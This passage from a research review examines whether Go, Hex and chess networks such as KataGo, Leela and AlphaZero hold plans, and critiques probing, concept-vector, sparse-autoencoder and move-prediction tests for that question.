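Go terms were easier to predict than ordinary words overall, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from a copy with random weights. The activations therefore contain information related to when people talk about a moyo, but it is less clear how much of that information concerns frameworks. Each score is the highest that any layer reached, so it doesn't show the gain over a probe on the raw board. Players also tend to discuss frameworks early in the game, and a probe could score above 0.5 just by detecting that the board is fairly empty. The ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, well above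 "moyo". Tomlin and colleagues think such words probably occur alongside particular Go concepts.

The comments are noisy labels. "White has a moyo", "White should have built a moyo" and "Black has ruined the moyo" all count as the same label. Tomlin and colleagues note that comments often mention things that never happened in the game and leave out things that the players already know. For comparison, they wrote rules to detect four patterns, such as walls and cuts, directly on the board. Probes for these patterns averaged 0.96 and 0.98 on the two networks, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the terms.

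Better comments would not fully solve the problem, because people played the games, and their aims may differ from the network's. Tomlin and colleagues also don't claim that the networks use this information to choose moves.

Other research on the internals of Go networks is less directly about plans. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) studies how Leela Zero reads ladders, which are a tactic. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2023) breaks down KataGo's estimate of who is winning into the effects of combinations of stones. This could show which stones make a framework valuable, but not whether KataGo intends to extend it.

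### "Long-term" concepts in Hex

Hex is a simpler game for studying regions. Two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build an unbroken chain between their own two sides of the board. There are no captures or draws. Players learn patterns that guarantee a connection before it is complete. In a bridge, for example, two stones of one color share two empty neighboring cells. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other and connects the stones.

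Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, looked for nine such concepts in an AlphaZero-style program that plays on a 9-by-9 board. They call a concept short-term if using it is enough to win, typically because the pattern is already connected to the player's sides, and long-term if the pattern is not yet connected to those sides. "Long-term" here does not mean that the program pursues an aim over many moves.

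For each concept they generated 2,500 boards. Boards with the concept contained only its pattern, placed somewhere on the board, and random enemy stones. Boards without it had the same numbers of stones, but the pattern's stones were scattered. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board using the same shuffle. The shuffled boards contain the same information, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex. Subtracting a probe's accuracy on shuffled boards from its accuracy on normal ones shows how much it gains from the way the network processes real Hex patterns.

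Probes could read both short-term and long-term concepts, though the long-term ones slightly less well. Long-term concepts were easiest to read in the middle layers, and short-term ones in the final layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, neither of which they tested. Short-term concepts may need information from the whole board, which takes more layers to gather, or they may sit near the output because they affect the next move directly.

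A program generated these boards, so no player had tried to build the patterns on them. The probes can therefore show that the network recognizes a bridge, but not that it planned to build one.

Lovering and colleagues also tested behavior, using 100 boards per concept. For the patterns that help a player connect, the opponent attacked the pattern and the program had to respond correctly or lose. By the end of training, the program could use all of these concepts to win. However, the patterns on the test boards were already connected to the sides, so the tests covered only short-term use. Nobody checked whether the program would work towards using a bridge that was still isolated.

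The program did worse with cells that neither player should fill because they can no longer affect the result. At the end of training, it still filled such cells in 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that it may not avoid wasted moves when they don't change the outcome. A test for intended regions should therefore use close games, since a network that is winning easily may play moves that serve no aim.

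They did not run a causal test. They did not change the activations to see whether the moves changed, or check whether the program misplays the boards on which it fails to recognize a concept.

### When a term and a move go together

*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, October 2026) tested a version of LoGos, a language model that recommends Go moves. It shows how a Go term can be linked to a choice of move even when the term does not match the board. The study examined the model's answers, not its activations, so its results do not show what a policy network represents.

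An atari is a move that threatens to capture stones on the next turn. It is sente if the opponent has to answer it, which lets the player keep the initiative. Chen and colleagues built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of one stone. In the first position of each pair, one move is an atari and about as good as the best alternative. In the second, the same move is not an atari and is a serious mistake. KataGo estimates the player's chance of winning after that mistake at 4.6% on average, compared with 48.6% after the alternative.

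The model labelled the move correctly in both positions in only 14.6% of pairs. In the second position, its win estimates clearly favored one of the two moves in only about 11% of cases where it wrongly labelled the move an atari, and about 5% of cases where it did not. When there was a clear preference, the estimates favored the mistake 90.8% of the time with the wrong label and 50.0% without it. The wrong label may have led the model to favor the move, or misreading the position may have caused both errors, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

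A probe for "moyo" could have the same weakness. Its signal might be high when a move extends a framework, but stay high after a small change to the board makes that framework worthless.

### Pairs with equal predicted ownership

None of these studies distinguishes a region that the network predicts it will own from one that it plans to build. Doing so would require pairs of positions for which KataGo predicts the same ownership of a region, but where White keeps strengthening the region in one position and plays elsewhere in the other, still getting it about as often.

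To identify a building move, let O(m) be White's average ownership of the region after a move m. KataGo can report ownership after each candidate move. The researcher compares the move that White plays with all moves that KataGo rates within one point of the best:

B(m) = O(m) − average O of all moves within one point of the best

If three moves are about equally good and lead to ownership of 0.52, 0.40 and 0.34, the average is 0.42. Playing the first gives B = 0.10, so White chose a move that leads to higher ownership of the region than two others that were about as good. Because KataGo would be judging its own moves, the researcher should also estimate ownership by having Leela Zero play the positions out.

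A suitable pair might look like this, with invented averages over 100 games from each position:

| | Position P | Position Q |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted white ownership of the region | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Building moves among White's next 10 moves | 4.1 | 0.8 |

Counting moves instead of final ownership also works when a player trades the region away. If White builds the region for ten moves and then exchanges it for something larger, those moves still count.

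The researcher would need to rule out two other explanations for the difference. First, White may play in the region because it is the most valuable part of the board. KataGo's analysis engine can forbid chosen moves for a set number of plies, so the researcher could measure how many points White loses by ignoring the region and keep only positions where the loss is small. Second, White may be answering Black's threats. To test this, the researcher could exclude White's replies to black moves inside the region or have Black pass, though passing is a better test for plans defined as sequences of moves.

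As with the matched Carlsbad positions, the researcher then trains two probes, one with the activations and one without, to distinguish P from Q. Both probes also get the raw board, named features such as the number of white stones around the region, and the complete ownership map. They need the complete map because two regions with the same average ownership can differ at individual points, and a lower value at one point may show where the network predicts an invasion. Both should also get the last five moves, which are part of KataGo's input and might show that White has just been building there.

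If the activations improve the prediction, they make some information about White's later choices easier to extract than the board and the ownership map do. If the activations do not improve it, the network may have no intended region, or the probe may be too weak to find it. Predicted ownership is a useful check on the method, because a probe that cannot extract it from the final layer is not working properly.

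The most informative pairs of positions would differ only in one stone far from the region. Chen and colleagues made their pairs by changing the location of one earlier move in a real game record, which keeps the history legal. A researcher could move a distant stone in the same way and keep the pairs in which the region's ownership map barely changes but White's building moves do. The stones in and around the region would then be identical in both positions, so a probe that reads only the activations there could not tell the positions apart by counting those stones. KataGo could still represent the difference in those activations, because some of its layers summarize the whole board and add the result to the activations at every point.

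## A plan as a goal that stays stable over many moves

In the matched Carlsbad positions, the probes test for a target at a single moment. Under a second definition, a network has a plan only if the signal for its goal lasts. The strength of the signal in a position is the weighted sum v · z, where z is the network's activations and v is the direction that represents the goal. If the goal is to play b5, the signal must rise when White begins to prepare the move, stay high while the preparation continues, and be lower along the lines that the program searches and rejects.

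Schut, Tomašev and colleagues come closest to using this definition in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They looked for directions that separate the lines AlphaZero prefers from the lines it rejects, then tested whether four of the world's best chess players could learn from the results.

### From search lines to concept vectors

Schut and colleagues define a plan as "a deliberate sequence of actions optimizing for one or more relevant concepts", where "deliberate" means that the sequence has an underlying reason. Every plan ultimately aims to win or draw, but each has narrower, intermediate aims, such as capturing a particular piece or controlling as much of the board as possible. They assume that plans in similar positions share these narrower aims, and that each aim corresponds to a vector in AlphaZero's activations.

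A static concept can be present in a single position. To find its vector, a researcher collects positions that contain the concept and requires v · z ≥ 0 in each. A dynamic concept appears only over a sequence of positions. Schut and colleagues search for dynamic concepts without human labels. They let AlphaZero search from a starting position, then take the line it likes best and a worse line from the same search. They run the network on every position in both lines and solve

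minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every depth t up to T

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations t plies into the preferred line and the worse line. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, sets most of those entries to zero, so v depends on few activations. Schut and colleagues also add worse lines that branch off from the preferred line later, up to depth T − 5. If a concept matters only to the side choosing the plan, they apply the condition at every second ply.

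A vector of zeros solves the problem as printed, since it satisfies every condition and has the smallest possible norm, but this solution is useless. A working version has to exclude it, for example by requiring v · z⁺(t) to exceed v · z⁻(t) by at least 1.

Schut and colleagues call planning active when AlphaZero prefers a line because it increases something, such as the activity of White's pieces, and prophylactic when AlphaZero prefers the line because it avoids something, such as the loss of a piece. For prophylactic planning, they reverse the inequality. But multiplying v by −1 also reverses the inequality and leaves the norm unchanged, so every "active" vector has a "prophylactic" counterpart that fits the same lines equally well. The optimization therefore can't distinguish pursuing one thing from avoiding its opposite, and someone has to work out from the positions which one AlphaZero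 is doing.

### A signal can beat the alternative without lasting

The condition compares two search lines at the same depth, not successive positions in one line, and the positions need not occur in a game. Three invented signals illustrate what this allows. White plays b5 on ply 5 in the preferred line, but in the rejected line prepares it too slowly and never plays it. The values are for the positions after plies 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

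| Signal | Preferred line | Rejected line | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that fades | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | Yes |
| White's expected result | 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.68, 0.70 | 0.55, 0.54, 0.52, 0.52, 0.50 | Yes |
| "White still wants to play b5" | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | No |

The first signal passes despite losing 80% of its strength. The third stays on until White reaches the goal and then switches off, as a goal signal should, but it fails the condition. The condition therefore favors signals for progress already made over signals for a goal that White has yet to reach.

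The second signal is the most serious problem. Schut and colleagues discard pairs of lines with similar value estimates and visit counts, because AlphaZero may have chosen between them arbitrarily. In the remaining pairs, the preferred line is usually the better one by AlphaZero's estimate. A vector that tracked only how good the position is for AlphaZero would therefore satisfy the conditions in most positions, and the network has to compute something like this to produce its value output.

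It is also easy to find a vector that satisfies the conditions in the original position. If T were 10, the preferred line and six worse lines would give at most 60 conditions, while one of the layers that Schut and colleagues use has 16,384 activations. Unless the differences between the lines are linearly dependent, some vector will satisfy all 60 conditions, whatever AlphaZero's reasons were for preferring the line.

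Better evidence comes from new positions. Schut and colleagues call a position a prototype of a concept if AlphaZero's preferred line there also scores higher on the same vector than a worse line at every depth. The depths are far from independent, so a random vector would probably pass ten such conditions more often than the roughly once in 1,000 tries expected if they were. If White wins a pawn on ply 1 of one line but not in the other, the two boards usually differ by that pawn at every later depth. A random vector that happened to respond to the extra pawn would then pass all ten conditions.

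### Teachable and new

Schut and colleagues apply two filters to the candidate vectors. The first tests whether another network can learn the concept. The student network is the latest version of AlphaZero from earlier in training that chooses the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They train the student to imitate the finished network on some of the prototypes and test it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

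Students that trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more on that concept than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play training. They also improved more than the other students on the random positions. The prototypes may therefore be good teaching material in general, and only part of the gain is evidence that they share one idea.

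The second filter tests whether the concept is new to people. Schut and colleagues try to rebuild each vector from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's own games, and then from those in human grandmasters' games. They keep the vector if AlphaZero's directions rebuild it more accurately, regardless of how many directions they use. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

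Neither filter tests whether the goal is stable. A student passes by choosing the right move in one position, and the novelty score doesn't involve a sequence of moves.

### The queen goes to d2, and b4 follows ten plies later

One prototype comes from a sharp middlegame in which White's king stands on b1. AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2, a quiet queen move. In the line it prefers after the reply 21...Rh7, White's main moves are these:

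| Ply | White's move | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.Qd2 | Stops a black knight from going to e4, protects f4 and prepares for b4 |
| 3 and 7 | 22.h5 and 24.g5 | Advance pawns on the kingside |
| 5 | 23.Rh3 | Brings a rook to the third rank |
| 9 | 25.Rf1 | Puts the other rook on the f-file, where White later plays f5 |
| 11 | 26.b4 | Sacrifices the pawn in front of White's own king |
| 17 | 29.Qb2 | Moves the queen to the file that the pawn has opened |
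| 21 | 31.Ra3 | Brings the rook from h3 across the board to attack Black's queen |
| 23 | 32.Bxa6 | Captures on a6, with an advantage for White |

Black takes the b-pawn with check, and White's king steps into the corner. Most players would hesitate to open lines towards their own king. The grandmaster who saw this puzzle before any teaching missed the idea. After studying AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster explained that Qd2 stops the knight, guards f4 and puts the queen on a better square if b4 comes later. The grandmaster also called the b4 break "not natural".

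This looks like a strategic plan because the queen and a rook take up positions early, play continues on the other side of the board, and both pieces then join an attack on the queenside. But the first two purposes of Qd2 would justify the move even if White never intended b4. The pawn advance also belongs to one continuation, and White might have played differently after another reply from Black. A search found the line, so the network alone may not have represented b4 on move 21.

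The vector could help decide this if its signal were already high after 21.Qd2, stayed high while White played on the kingside, and were low after an equally good queen move that did not support b4. The article gives the moves but not the signal's strength at each ply.

"White is aiming for b4" is an unlikely reading of the vector, because a second prototype of the same concept doesn't involve the b-pawn. In that position AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, provokes Black's pawn to h6, and retreats the bishop to e3. Four moves after Bg5, it gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works because the pawn on h6 weakens Black's king; if the pawn were still on h7, White would be lost. The two positions might share something broad, such as improving one's pieces before a long-term sacrifice, but Schut and colleagues admit that the exact link is unclear. If the vector stands for something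 that broad, it describes a way of playing that White would not complete at any particular moment.

The concept was also positively linked to one that people have already named, Stockfish's term for White's space, so space is one of the ordinary features to rule out before calling the vector a goal.

### What the grandmasters learned

The four players were all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles drawn from three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and finally solved new puzzles from those concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

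| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. On the concept with the b4 puzzle, one grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

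Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with a total gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which would still be unlikely by chance alone.

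The cause of the gain is less clear. No comparison group of players studied ordinary AlphaZero positions, although the experiment with student networks included that comparison. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance. The players may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think players of this strength are less susceptible to it. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

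Even a large study with a comparison group would not test the second definition. It could show that the prototypes share something that strong players can learn, but players can learn to recognize a type of position even if AlphaZero had no goal that stayed stable over many moves.

### Steering on the Strategic Test Suite

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, includes a test of whether concept vectors affect the choice of move. Schut and colleagues added a concept vector to the network's activations with a small weight, β = 0.01, and looked at the effect on its play in positions from the Strategic Test Suite, which experts sorted by theme.

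This test comes closer to causal evidence than the search conditions do, because it changes the activations and leaves the board alone. But the paper reports no comparison with random vectors of the same size. If two moves are almost equally likely, many small changes to the activations could reverse their order, and some would happen to favor the move the experts recommend. Changing the activations along a general "better position" direction might also improve play without involving the theme.

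The test also measures only one move per position. A vector for advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns could make b4 more likely now but have no effect on what White does five moves later, so a test of stability would have to steer the model toward the plan over a whole episode.

### Poupart's contrastive features

Poupart's sparse autoencoder for Leela extended the idea of dynamic concepts. It has common features (c) for what a good line and a worse one share, and differentiating features (d) for how they differ. Besides the usual penalties for inaccurate or crowded descriptions, training adds

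‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

where + and − mark the good line and the worse one, and ⊙ multiplies the two sets of features entry by entry. The first term is small when the common features are the same in both lines. The second is small when no differentiating feature is active in both. A further term trains the d-features to help a linear probe tell good lines from bad.

| Features given to the probe | F1 | Precision | Recall |
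|---|---|---|---|
| Common (c) | 0.537 | 0.541 | 0.534 |
| Differentiating (d) | 0.566 | 0.575 | 0.557 |
| Both | 0.578 | 0.584 | 0.571 |

If good and worse lines are equally common in the test data, as the pairing suggests, these figures correspond to accuracies of about 54%, 57% and 58%. A probe that labelled every line "good" would have an F1 of 0.67, higher than any of the three, because its recall would be perfect.

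Poupart writes that the probe did better with the c-features, but the table shows the opposite. If the table is right, the split worked very slightly. If the text is right, the split failed, because the features that should have been the same in both lines were the more informative ones. Either way, the scores are too low to be good evidence of features for plans.

Poupart also reports that the c-features had overfitted to certain lines, so they worked somewhat like look-up tables. The two features Poupart chose as examples seem to respond to the protection of pieces and to threats by a rook, which are closer to tactics than to a long-term goal. Because the method treats each depth separately, nothing in the training encourages a feature to stay active from one depth to the next.

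Leela flips the board when Black is to move, which complicates any test of stability because a feature can respond to different things on White's turns and on Black's. Poupart calls this a "blinking" problem. A signal that seems to switch off after every ply may be steady when one looks only at White's turns.

### Measuring how long a feature lasts

Research on language models has produced better tools for measuring persistence. A sparse autoencoder normally describes each token separately, although a topic can last for pages. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) sets aside 20% of the features for lasting content and trains them to be similar at neighboring tokens and different across unrelated texts. On a sequence that joined a passage by Newton, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita, these features changed at the boundaries between the texts, while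 an ordinary sparse autoencoder's features fluctuated from token to token.

This training rewards features for changing slowly, so their slowness would not be a finding about the network. The training would also be risky in chess, where a feature could earn the reward just by detecting the pawn structure.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, began by measuring persistence in ordinary sparse autoencoders, whose training does not reward it. Their measure also works for a single concept vector:

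R(τ) = (average signal τ steps after the feature is active − overall average) / (average signal when it is active − overall average)

R is 1 if the signal has kept its full strength after τ steps, and 0 if it has returned to its usual level. Luo and colleagues compared normal documents with shuffled ones, in which each sentence came from a different document. R fell more slowly in the normal documents, so the signals reflected something that runs through a whole text. How long the signals lasted varied widely between features.

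They then trained a new kind of autoencoder that learns a separate rate of decay for each feature:

state(t) = λ × state(t − 1) + (1 − λ) × activation(t)

Features with a high λ, which change slowly, carried information about the current subject. A linear probe using only the slowest features could identify the subject almost as well as one using features selected with subject labels. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues had the network read text containing a malicious instruction and tested for signs of it up to 350 tokens after the text. Slow features still carried a sign of it at distances where the fast features' accuracy had fallen towards chance.

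The measure R transfers to chess more safely than the new autoencoder. A language model can look back at earlier tokens, so its later activations may carry earlier context. A memoryless chess network can't, so the state in the formula above would be a memory that the researcher had added. With λ = 0.9, the state keeps 48% of its strength seven steps after the activation has dropped to zero. A researcher who read the state could therefore believe that Leela was still following a plan it had dropped.

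A goal might also produce an uneven signal. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that features for concepts in language models commonly activate at scattered positions, so its method averages the activations over a whole span of text before looking for features. In chess, a minority-attack feature might be strong on Rab1 and b4 but weak on the move in between, when White has to save a bishop. A test that required a strong signal on every move would then miss a real plan. A fairer test would average over several of White's turns and check that the signal returns after an interruption.

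### Following a goal through played games

None of these studies follows a concept vector through successive positions in games that a chess network plays. Banaee and Lowry tracked strategies through played games, but they used hand-made measurements of the board rather than network activations. For example, they recognized a positional sacrifice in the two moves after move 13 of Petrosian against Pachman (1961).

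The missing test could use the minority attack, because it has a recognizable end. The researcher first finds a vector for the goal of playing b5, using Schut and colleagues' optimization with different lines. White should prepare b5 in one line and something else in the other, and AlphaZero or Leela should rate the two about equally, so that the vector can't separate them by which position is better. Both lines should stop before b5 is played, so that a signal that switches off when the plan is completed can still qualify. The researcher then fixes the vector, including its sign, and writes down in advance what will count as completing or refuting the plan.

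Next, the network plays new games, and the researcher records v · z on each of White's turns. Part of this signal may come from ordinary features. To remove that part, the researcher fits a second model on other games that predicts the signal from White's expected result, the pawn structure, the material and a list of named features, and subtracts the prediction:

remainder(t) = v · z(t) − predicted signal(t)

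The terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as king safety and space, would be a good start for the list. Sandmann and colleagues show how to put them in a suitable form, by relabelling "White" and "Black" as "mine" and "opponent's" according to who is to move. The list needs to be long because McGrath and colleagues could predict many human concepts from AlphaZero's activations, and the vector could mix several of them. The researcher should calculate these features from the board instead of reading them from the network with probes. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probes for human concepts were much less accurate in deep layers, and Schut and colleagues' vectors come from late layers. Inaccurate probes would leave ordinary features in the remainder.

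The researcher then measures R on the remainder. Some features last only because much of the board stays the same, and a comparison based on Luo and colleagues' shuffled documents can account for them. For each game in which the signal is high at move 12, the researcher compares the position at move 18 with one from move 18 of another game. The two positions have the same pawns and about the same expected result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the remainder averages 0 overall and 2.0 when the signal is high. If it averages 1.2 six moves later in the same games, R is 0.6. If it averages 0.5 in the matched positions, R there is 0.25. The difference of 0.35 is persistence that the matched features do not explain. If both values of R were 0.6, the test would not support a stable goal.

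Persistence alone is still not enough, because a feature that the researcher forgot to list could last just as long. The stronger part of the test concerns the moments when a goal signal ought to change and its rivals ought not to:

| Event in the game | Signal for the goal of b5 | Signal for White's expected result | Signal for the pawn structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black attacks a bishop and White moves it | Stays, or dips and returns | Stays about the same | Stays |
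| Black loses a pawn on the kingside, and White continues with b5 | Stays | Rises | May change slightly |
| Black rearranges the pieces so that b5 would always lose material | Falls | May fall slightly | Stays |
| White plays b5 and wins the weak pawn on c6 | Falls | Rises | Changes |

The last event separates a goal from an evaluation most clearly. When the attack succeeds, White's position is at its best, so a vector for "good position" should reach its highest values just as a vector for the goal of playing b5 switches off. A second vector, for attacking the pawn on c6, might rise when White's pawn reaches b5 and fall when White captures on c6. If the second signal replaced the first in this way across many games, that would be much better evidence for an organized plan than one long-lasting signal.

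No pawn moves in the third event, so it separates the goal from the pawn structure. But if White keeps preparing an advance that no longer works, the signal should stay high, because the network has kept its goal and misevaluated the position.

A vector that fades after six plies could still be accurate, because AlphaZero may have held the goal for only six plies. Schut and colleagues remark that AlphaZero switches between the two sides of the board more readily than people do, and they note in their preprint that it changes plans quickly. The researcher can check by comparing the fading with the moves. If the signal falls in the games where White turns to e4 and holds in the games where White continues towards b5, the vector works and the goals are short-lived. If it falls equally in both, the vector has not captured the goal.

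## A plan as a consistent sequence of moves

Under a third definition, a player has a plan if a single aim explains a series of its moves better than the assumption that it chose each one only for its strength in the current position. Researchers can test this definition from the moves alone, so it also applies to a complete program with search, or to a person.

### Scoring one aim against separate best replies

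The test compares two models that predict White's moves over the next 10 to 20 plies. One model sees only the current position. The other also receives a plan label, such as "minority attack". The score is

S = Σ [ln P(m_t | x_t, g) − ln P(m_t | x_t)]

Here x_t is the position before White's move m_t, and g is the label, which stays the same throughout. If S is positive, the label made White's moves more likely.

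In the continuation where White reached b5 only at ply 13, White's first move, Rab1, suggests the label, and the models then predict White's other six moves. The probabilities are invented.

| Ply | White's move | Position only | Position and label | Contribution to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 5 | b4 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 7 | axb4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 9 | Bxf6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
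| 11 | Rfc1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 13 | b5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

S is about 2.5, so the label makes the whole sequence 12.5 times as likely. The two captures add nothing to S because White would probably play them under any plan. One game is weak evidence, but if S averaged 0.5 per game with a standard deviation of 2, 400 games would give a standard error of 0.1.

The label has to come from moves before the stretch. If someone labels the game after seeing b5, the label partly reflects that move, and S will tend to be positive even for a player that chose between b5 and e4 by tossing a coin. Trying many labels and keeping the best one also inflates S. With 20 equally likely plans, the correction for this can be as large as ln 20, or about 3.0, which would more than cancel the 2.5 in the example.

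Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made a similar comparison for an object moving through a grid. They treated the object either as an agent heading for one of four balloons or as a device reacting to the cell in front of it and its own last move. They scored each explanation by its negative log-likelihood, so lower is better. When the object went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation scored 11.3 and the device explanation 18.2. When it ran in circles, they scored 37.5 and 18.0 respectively.

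In another path, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. A single fixed goal explained this badly, scoring 92.1 against 64.5 for the device (lower is better), but a model that allowed occasional changes of goal scored 30.3. A chess version also needs to allow changes of goal. Otherwise, Botvinnik's switch from the queenside to the center could count as evidence that he had no plan.

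The result also depends on the position-only model. A memoryless network's move probabilities depend only on its current input. If the researcher uses those exact probabilities as the position-only model, no label taken from earlier moves can improve on them on average, and no memoryless network can pass. The comparison therefore needs a simpler model of separate best replies, for example

P(m | x) proportional to exp(β × V(x, m))

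V is a strong engine's estimate of White's expected result after the move, and β sets how strictly White prefers stronger moves. The model with the label adds a bonus γ inside the exponential for moves that serve the aim. The researcher fits β and γ on other games. A positive score means that including the aim predicts White's moves better than move strength alone, though this could still be due to a general preference for queenside pawn moves.

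The aim can also be too broad. "Win the game" also fits moves that are each chosen separately as the best reply, and "play on the queenside" predicts moves less precisely than "play b5". *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores agents by how well a proposed goal predicts their actions. In one experiment, the score for the stated goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when the goal region grew from one square to four. The best policy still headed for the same part of the region, so a narrower goal described it better.

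Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that there is no general way to choose between a goal and a more detailed version of it. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The score S depends on the researcher's list of aims, but once that list is fixed, researchers can test empirically whether "b5" predicts White's moves better than "e4".

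The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) explains that many methods for recognizing plans choose from a library of known plans. A network that learned by playing itself may follow a plan that nobody has named, and that plan would be missing from the library.

### What earlier moves add in human games

The closest published data come from models that predict human moves. *Chessformer* reports that a small model predicted 54.0% of moves from the current position alone and 55.4% when it also received the seven positions before it. Giving it 31 earlier positions instead of seven brought no further gain. The improvement from history shrank steadily as players' ratings rose. If history helped mainly because players follow plans, one would expect the improvement to be at least as large for strong players.

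Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, found a larger effect: adding the last 20 moves raised accuracy by 5.24 percentage points over a position-only version of the model. Openings may explain part of the difference, since the *Chessformer* test left out the first ten moves of each game, and Kumar S lists opening preferences among what the move history captures.

The history also reflects a player's habits, which is a problem for plan labels. Someone who has just advanced two queenside pawns may simply like advancing pawns. A label based on those moves would then improve the predictions even if the player had no plan. When a single network plays against itself, differences between players can't cause this, but the network may still tend to play certain kinds of moves.

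### Waiting moves and passes

Researchers can also change the game and see whether White still pursues the aim. For example, they can have Black make harmless waiting moves, such as moving the king between g8 and h8. Suppose b4 and e4 are equally promising at the start. One network plays Rab1, b4, a4 and b5, while another plays Rab1, f3, b4 and Kh1. An engine might rate all eight moves as good, but only the first network's moves carry out a single aim.

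Success in this test is weak evidence of a plan. Once the rook is on b1 and Black does nothing, b4 may be the strongest move, so a player choosing each move separately would play it too. Failure can also mislead, because each waiting move improves White's position, and after enough of them White may win with almost anything. Rajcic and Søgaard describe the extreme case of a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so random steps look the same as optimal ones. Three or four waiting moves are therefore more informative than ten, and an engine should confirm that b4 and e4 remain about equally good.

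The test is simpler in Go because players may pass. If White has started a framework on the right and Black passes, White gets two moves in a row, and the researcher can check whether both strengthen the framework. The position should not contain a weak black group, or White may use the extra move to capture it.

A pass is legal at any time but unusual in the middle of a game. Players normally pass when no useful moves remain, and two passes in a row end the game. KataGo's input includes the last five moves, so the network might treat the pass as a sign that the game is almost over. As a check, Black could instead waste the turn without giving that sign, by playing a stone deep inside territory that is already secure.

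Chess has no pass, but a researcher can edit the input so that Black skips a turn, which programmers call a null move. This can take the network outside its training data. The skipped turn can leave two identical boards in a row in the input history, which never happens in a real game because every legal move changes the board. Jenner and colleagues found that an altered history sometimes changes Leela's output a lot.

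The version of Leela that ignores history avoids this problem. As long as Black is not in check, a single null move gives it a board that could have come from a normal game. But after four or five null moves, White has a lead that a competent opponent would never have allowed, and the training games contain few such positions. If the network then stopped playing toward b5, it might have lacked a plan or misjudged an unfamiliar board. Too many legal waiting moves would also lead to unfamiliar boards, but the game record would still be legal.

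### Interrupting the plan and blocking its target

A forced exchange tests whether White returns to the aim after an interruption. In the example above, Black attacked the bishop with ...h6, and White exchanged it for a knight before continuing with Rfc1 and b5. A researcher could arrange such exchanges at different moments and compare how often b5 follows with and without them. White should have only one good answer to each interruption, and the exchange should not make b5 much stronger or weaker.

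A memoryless network needs history planes to treat resuming a plan differently from choosing it for the first time. The researcher could make some interruptions longer than seven plies, so that the input no longer shows White's preparatory moves. If White then returned to b5 less often than after short interruptions, the history might have been helping, although a longer interruption usually also changes more of the board.

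A player can also fail this test despite having a plan. The chess engine in *Ailed* (2026) stores an explicit plan, by default two of its own moves and the expected reply between them. If the opponent plays a different reply, the engine discards the plan. It would then look like a player without plans, even though it had one in memory a move earlier.

Another test is to block a move the plan calls for. If Black plays ...b5 after White's b4, White's b-pawn can no longer advance. White's next step should depend on how the researcher described the aim. If the aim was to play b5, White should give it up. If it was to create and attack a weak pawn on c6, White can continue by bringing a knight to c5 and pressing on the c-file. The researcher has to write down these predictions before seeing the games, because afterwards almost any continuation could be explained as pursuing a broad aim or reasonably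 abandoning a narrow one.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives a small tactical example of such a change. When White has a pawn on b2, the network, playing Black, pushes a pawn to b4 to trap a white rook on b3. Without the pawn on b2, it abandons the idea. The network's choice evidently depends on whether the idea works, but a player who looked only for the best move would behave the same way.

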